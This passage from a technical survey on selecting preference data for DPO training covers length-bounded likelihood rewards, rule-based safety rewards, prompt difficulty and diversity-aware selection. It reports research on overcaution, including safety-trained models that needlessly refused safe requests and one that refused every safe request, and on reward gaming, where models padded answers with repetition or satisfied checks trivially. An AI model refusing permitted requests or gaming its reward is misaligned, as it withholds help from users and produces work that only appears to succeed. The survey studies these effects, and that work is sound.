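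Simply rewarding a high ℓ fails, because repetition is easy to predict. When the researchers tried it on the smallest model, the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repeated phrases, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore sets a range for each prompt. Before training, the reference model writes one answer with the constraint and one without it. Their values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, are normally the lower and upper limits:

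- Below ℓ₀, the answer gets only the constraint reward.
- Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, it gets the constraint reward plus a bonus of 0.1, provided that it satisfies at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, it gets nothing.

Both limits are necessary. Without the lower one, quality fell to 2.16, as low as with checks alone. Without the upper one, it fell to 3.51. Strengthening the ordinary KL penalty could not replace them. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve quality, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% under CALIF.

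The table compares CALIF with the reward-model bonus. The studies used different models and quality measures, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

| Study | Reward | IFBench (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues | before training | 25.5 | 33.5% on AlpacaEval 2 |
| | checks only | 44.6 | 21.3% |
| | checks and reward model | 30.0 | 31.6% |
| Yoon and colleagues | before training | 26.98 | 4.51 out of 10 |
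| | checks only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| | CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Both remedies restored most or all of the quality, but CALIF kept only 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction and the reward-model bonus kept only 24%. Some of the lost compliance was probably worth little, since "config" counts as a success in the rows for checks only. On three other benchmarks, where detailed criteria cover both the constraints and the content, CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 measures, while models trained on checks alone beat them on 14.

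Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood bonus with one from a judge model. For the Tülu model, a 30-billion-parameter judge led to slightly better answers than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9% against 29.8%). The judge had an advantage in quality scores because it used the same instructions as the final evaluation. CALIF needs only one extra pass of the reference model per answer.

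Probability is still a rough substitute for quality. G, the wrong explanation of the sky, could be as probable as C if it is fluent and on topic. The method also assumes that the reference model answers plain requests well. A DPO pipeline already has the reference model and the samples, so a developer could require chosen answers to fall within the range, though Yoon and colleagues tested the method only in online training.

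### When refusing is the safest way to pass

In safety training, a refusal passes any rule against harmful content, even when the request was safe, so the rules also have to penalise refusing safe requests.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI built such rules. A written policy sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly and those, such as messages about self-harm, that it should decline with sympathy. The researchers broke the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

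helpfulness reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The weights w are fitted to sets of four artificial answers to each prompt, ranked by the policy. For a harmful request, a clean refusal should rank above a judgemental one, and both should rank above an answer that complies. The fitting procedure looks for weights that put the total rewards in this order, at least one point apart.

The researchers then trained models with PPO. Team members reviewed the models' answers to 283 safe requests and 70 that called for a refusal, without knowing which model had written each answer.

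| Safety training | Unsafe answers (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Human rankings | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The rules gave the best balance, but human rankings gave the safest model. A developer who thinks one unsafe answer is worse than several needless refusals might prefer the rankings.

A model from an earlier run on the human rankings had refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a low-ranked refusal, and across the dataset, refusals counted as good three times as often as they counted as bad. This imbalance caused the needless refusals even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers fixed the problem by replacing one of the weaker answers to every safe prompt with a refusal. The same imbalance could arise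 in DPO pairs. If a model rarely refuses safe requests when it generates the candidates, few pairs will have a needless refusal as the rejected answer, while a refusal will be the preferred answer in every pair from a harmful request.

Meta used a simpler rule for Llama 2, with one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness. During PPO, an answer's reward was its safety score if the prompt had a safety tag or the safety score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. According to *Llama 2*, this threshold flagged 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

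The second figure would be much lower on everyday requests. If half of the test answers were unsafe, for example, the two figures imply that the threshold also flagged about 7% of the safe ones. At that rate, if only 1% of answers to everyday requests were unsafe, more than nine in ten flagged answers would be safe.

Such a switch would also distort the selection of DPO pairs. If two answers both have a helpfulness score of 0.9 but have safety scores of 0.14 and 0.16, the first receives 0.14 and the second 0.9. A rule that keeps the pairs with the widest score gaps would therefore favour this pair, even though its answers barely differ in safety.

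The report tested how the amount of safety data affected refusals, but not how the threshold did. More safety data led to more needless refusals. With all the safety data, the model still refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, and its average helpfulness score did not change. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Developers who tested only ordinary requests would have missed most of the problem.

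Neither company's refusal figures come from DPO-trained models, which may behave differently. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training two models with DPO on pairs meant to encourage refusals made them refuse unsafe requests less often. A developer who uses safety rules to select DPO pairs therefore needs to count both harmful answers and needless refusals after training.

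## Which prompts and kinds of answer drop out of the training data?

A prompt drops out of the training data when all its candidate answers get the same score, because they can't form a preference pair. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, this removes the prompts that the model always solves and those it never solves.

### When does a prompt yield a pair?

Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and developers sample N candidates. All of them are right with probability p^N and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so the prompt yields a preference pair with probability

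1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

With eight sampled answers, the chance of getting at least one correct and one incorrect answer to form a preference pair is about 99% for a prompt that the model solves half the time, but only 34% for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. For a 95% chance of a pair, a prompt that the model solves half the time needs six samples, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 59.

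A weak model can lose almost all of its training data. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model got 0.08% of its GSM8K answers right when its instructions contained no examples. At that rate, only about 40 of 6,400 groups of eight answers would include both right and wrong ones. Instructions with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3% and the share of mixed groups to 80%. The paper used GRPO, which also skips groups whose answers all receive the same reward.

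Developers can avoid some of this waste by estimating p in advance. In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) had a smaller model attempt each problem 16 times and used its success rates to pick problems for a seven-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. This cut the share of useless groups in the first ten training steps by 55%, with no clear change in accuracy. Picking problems this way also concentrates training further on those of medium difficulty.

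Fine-tuning on right answers distorts the data differently. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) gives a formula in which filtering weights each question by its acceptance rate. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time therefore appears 19 times as often as one it gets right 5% of the time. DPO with one pair per prompt gives these two questions equal weight and gives more to those in between. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one increases the weight on those middle questions further. If p is the probability that the model answers correctly, eight candidates then give 8 × 7 × p(1 − p) pairs on average, which is 14 at p = 0.5 and 2.7 at p = 0.05.

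Thresholds on learned scores have a similar effect. If each prompt's scores are normally distributed, the RS-DPO rule with 16 candidates and a minimum gap of 1.73 yields about 27 pairs from a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, but fewer than two from a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. LLM-jp-4 requires both a minimum top score and a minimum gap, which removes prompts with no high-scoring answer as well as prompts whose answers all score similarly high.

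### Giving hard problems more samples

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *DART-Math* that MetaMathQA, a popular set of synthetic solutions for fine-tuning, was strongly tilted towards easy problems. Its developers had sampled the same number of solutions for every MATH problem and kept those with correct answers. This produced no new solutions for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest of five levels. That level had the most problems in the original set but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions.

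Tong and colleagues tried two remedies. One keeps sampling until every problem has 40 right answers. The other collects right answers in proportion to how often the model fails each problem, up to 192 for the hardest. A limit on attempts stops the sampling on problems that the model cannot solve. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning on about 590,000 examples.

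| Model | Equal samples | Equal right answers | More right answers for hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two models that were already better at mathematics gained only about a point. Favouring hard problems also lowered accuracy on the easy GSM8K problems by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Guaranteeing one correct answer for each hard problem hardly helped, so the models seem to have needed many solutions to each problem. Sampling took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of GPU time.

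Later methods use attempts more selectively. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes making two attempts at each problem, then ten and finally 100 at those that remain. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025), a model that processes images as well as text corrects its discarded wrong answers, much as in PACE.

Tong and colleagues did not use DPO, so applying their result to it is an inference. DPO would also need extra samples for very easy problems, because their samples lack the wrong answers it needs to form pairs. Extra attempts at hard problems would also add more answers that are correct by luck despite faulty reasoning.

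### The case for dropping prompts

For open-ended conversation, some studies recommend the opposite. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each prompt and counted a prompt as harder the lower their average reward. They trained models with DPO on the best and worst of five answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

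| Prompts | Tülu 3 SFT model | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| All | 34.4 | 29.2 |
| Random 30% | 33.5 | 27.9 |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9 | 31.4 |

Xiao and colleagues suggest using AlpacaEval 2 scores to choose how many prompts to keep, which makes that benchmark a lenient test of the result. On Arena-Hard, training on the easiest 30% of prompts beat training on the full set by only 1.3 and 1.9 points. For the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hardest quarter of the prompts worked about as well as an equal number of easier ones (34.3% against 34.8%).

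Using better answers as the chosen responses to hard prompts, either the best of 20 samples or an answer from a 70-billion-parameter model, gave no improvement over the ordinary full set. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these prompts exceed the model's capacity. But a chosen answer from another model also differs in style from the model's own rejected answer, which may have cancelled out the benefit. A low average reward could also mean that the reward model undervalues good answers to that kind of prompt, although GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with the grouping in more than 85% of cases.

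Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked existing preference pairs by the DPO loss of models that had not trained on them, and kept the easiest half, meaning the pairs with the lowest loss. With this selection, a Mistral model had a length-controlled win rate of 27.1%, against 15.1% for ordinary DPO, and a Llama model had 24.9%, against 18.2%. The comparison is loose because the ordinary DPO figures came from another paper. The hardest 40% of pairs still did harm when their labels were reversed, so labelling errors were probably not the main cause. The best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a three-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion.

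These results conflict with DART-Math less than they appear to. Tong and colleagues could check the answers to hard problems and tested their models on difficult mathematics, whereas the conversation studies relied on learned preferences and tested general requests. In both settings, the choice of prompts mattered less for stronger or larger models.

### Can a tenth of the prompts be enough?

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts by how much the candidates' scores differ. For every two candidates, they compute σ(r₁ − r₂), the predicted probability that the first one wins, and then average the squared distance of these probabilities from one half. This preference variance is 0 when all scores are equal and cannot exceed 0.25. For the eight candidates in the sky example, it is about 0.10. The scorer's mistake about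 C has no special effect, because the measure doesn't account for whether the scores are correct.

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full set, and an Arena-Hard score of 30.3%, against 28.8%. With standard errors of one to two points, it is safer to conclude that the selected tenth did about as well as the full set. The comparison includes no random tenth, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed. Xiao and colleagues lost only about a point by keeping a random 30%. When Guo and colleagues compared halves of the data, the high-variance half beat a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. They also describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but the labels came from AI feedback, so the result is weak evidence of how many human judgements a developer could save.

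Their theory offers limited support. Under their first theorem, a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, measured with the model's implicit rewards. These rewards are all zero when training starts, so the bound would allow no learning from any prompt at the first step. This happens because the winner and loser in the proof are drawn at random from the model, without using the labels. A second theorem uses the reward model's scores instead, but adds error terms that may be large.

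AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard also could not show what happened on the prompts that selection removed. Both use general requests and, in this study, the same judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Candidate answers can score alike because they are all good, as with the paper's example "Are you an AI assistant?", or because they share a fault. If eight answers to a medical question repeat the same false claim, their scores have low variance and selection drops the prompt, which would barely affect a general win rate even though the model needs correcting there.

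Skipping prompts that the model already handles well may also make it worse at them. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes training a multimodal model only on drafts that a critic judged inadequate. Scores on initially easy prompts fell by one to four points out of 100. Part of that drop may be chance, since prompts picked for their high first scores tend to score lower the second time. The method was also not DPO, so the result may not carry over to it. Developers who drop prompts can check for such losses by testing the trained model on a sample of the dropped prompts.

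Rewriting poor prompts is an alternative to dropping them. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that low-quality prompts lowered the scores of both the best and the worst sampled answers, and proposes refining the prompts before sampling. This keeps their topics in the data, but the model then trains on clearer requests than many users write.

### How selection narrows the answers

A prompt can stay in the data while most kinds of good answer to it disappear. A small β magnifies slight differences in score. At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 points multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about seven. Always choosing the top-scoring candidate adds to the loss, because an answer that scores slightly lower never becomes the chosen one.

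*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the selection rule but keeps the DPO loss. Its method, DivPO, forms one pool of candidates near the top score and another near the bottom. The most unusual answer in the top pool becomes the chosen answer, and the most common answer in the bottom pool becomes the rejected one. The parameter ρ sets each pool's width as a share of the range between the lowest and highest scores. In the sky example, ρ = 30% puts A, B, C and D in the top pool, so C could become the chosen answer if its wording were the most unusual of the four.

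The simplest measure of unusualness is a low probability under the model. In free text, an answer's total probability falls with its length, so this measure would probably pick A, the longest answer. To avoid this problem, the main experiment used prompts for exactly five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 100 answers for each of 5,000 titles, and a reward model scored them. The table shows the number of different words in 16 new answers to the same title and the win rate against the original model, as judged by the same reward model.

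| Training | Different words | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the best answer | 22.8 | 82.9 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.1 | 83.5 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7 |

Ordinary DPO removed about a third of the variety. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's answers were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, but its win rate was 16 points lower, although the paper's abstract reports this gain with "similar win rates". At a similar win rate, the gain was about 10%. Raising β or sampling more randomly also restores variety, but Lanchantin and colleagues found that DivPO's answers were at least as varied as those of the alternatives at any given quality.

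Increasing variety reduced quality much less when the scorer rated all acceptable answers equally. In a second task, the model generated a person's first name, city and occupation, and a rule-based reward checked only the format. With DPO on fixed samples, 20.4% of the values in valid answers were unique. With fresh samples during training, the figure fell to 8.5%, although the reward did not depend on which name the model chose. DivPO with fresh samples reached 54.1%, and 99.8% of its answers still had the right format.

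Other methods act before or after selection. Song describes one that widens the pool of candidates by asking the model for several plausible answers and their likelihoods, and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### Whose preferences does one scorer override?

Selection may remove answers that some users prefer. Suppose 70% of users want a direct recommendation, 30% want a list of options, and the SFT model writes each kind half the time. A reward model fitted to everyone's votes scores recommendations log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than lists. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the optimal model recommends 70% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. Best-against-worst selection removes the disagreement even earlier, when the training pairs are built, because the recommendation wins every pair that contains one answer of each kind.

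A minimum score gap of 1.73 would discard pairs that differ only in this respect, but it would not make the data neutral. If quality adds to the score, a recommendation must be 0.88 points better than a list to enter the data as the chosen answer, while a list must be 2.58 points better than a recommendation. DivPO would not reliably help, because it favours rare answers and the lists in this example are not rare.

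Overall accuracy and win rates don't reveal this problem. A scorer that always prefers recommendations agrees with 70% of the votes, about the same accuracy as the reward models behind RSO, whose errors could come from random disagreement or from overriding a consistent group. If the trained model always recommends, it wins 60% of comparisons with the SFT model, counting ties as half a win, but only 25% among users who want options. To detect the problem, developers need to know which votes came from the same people and report win rates for each group.
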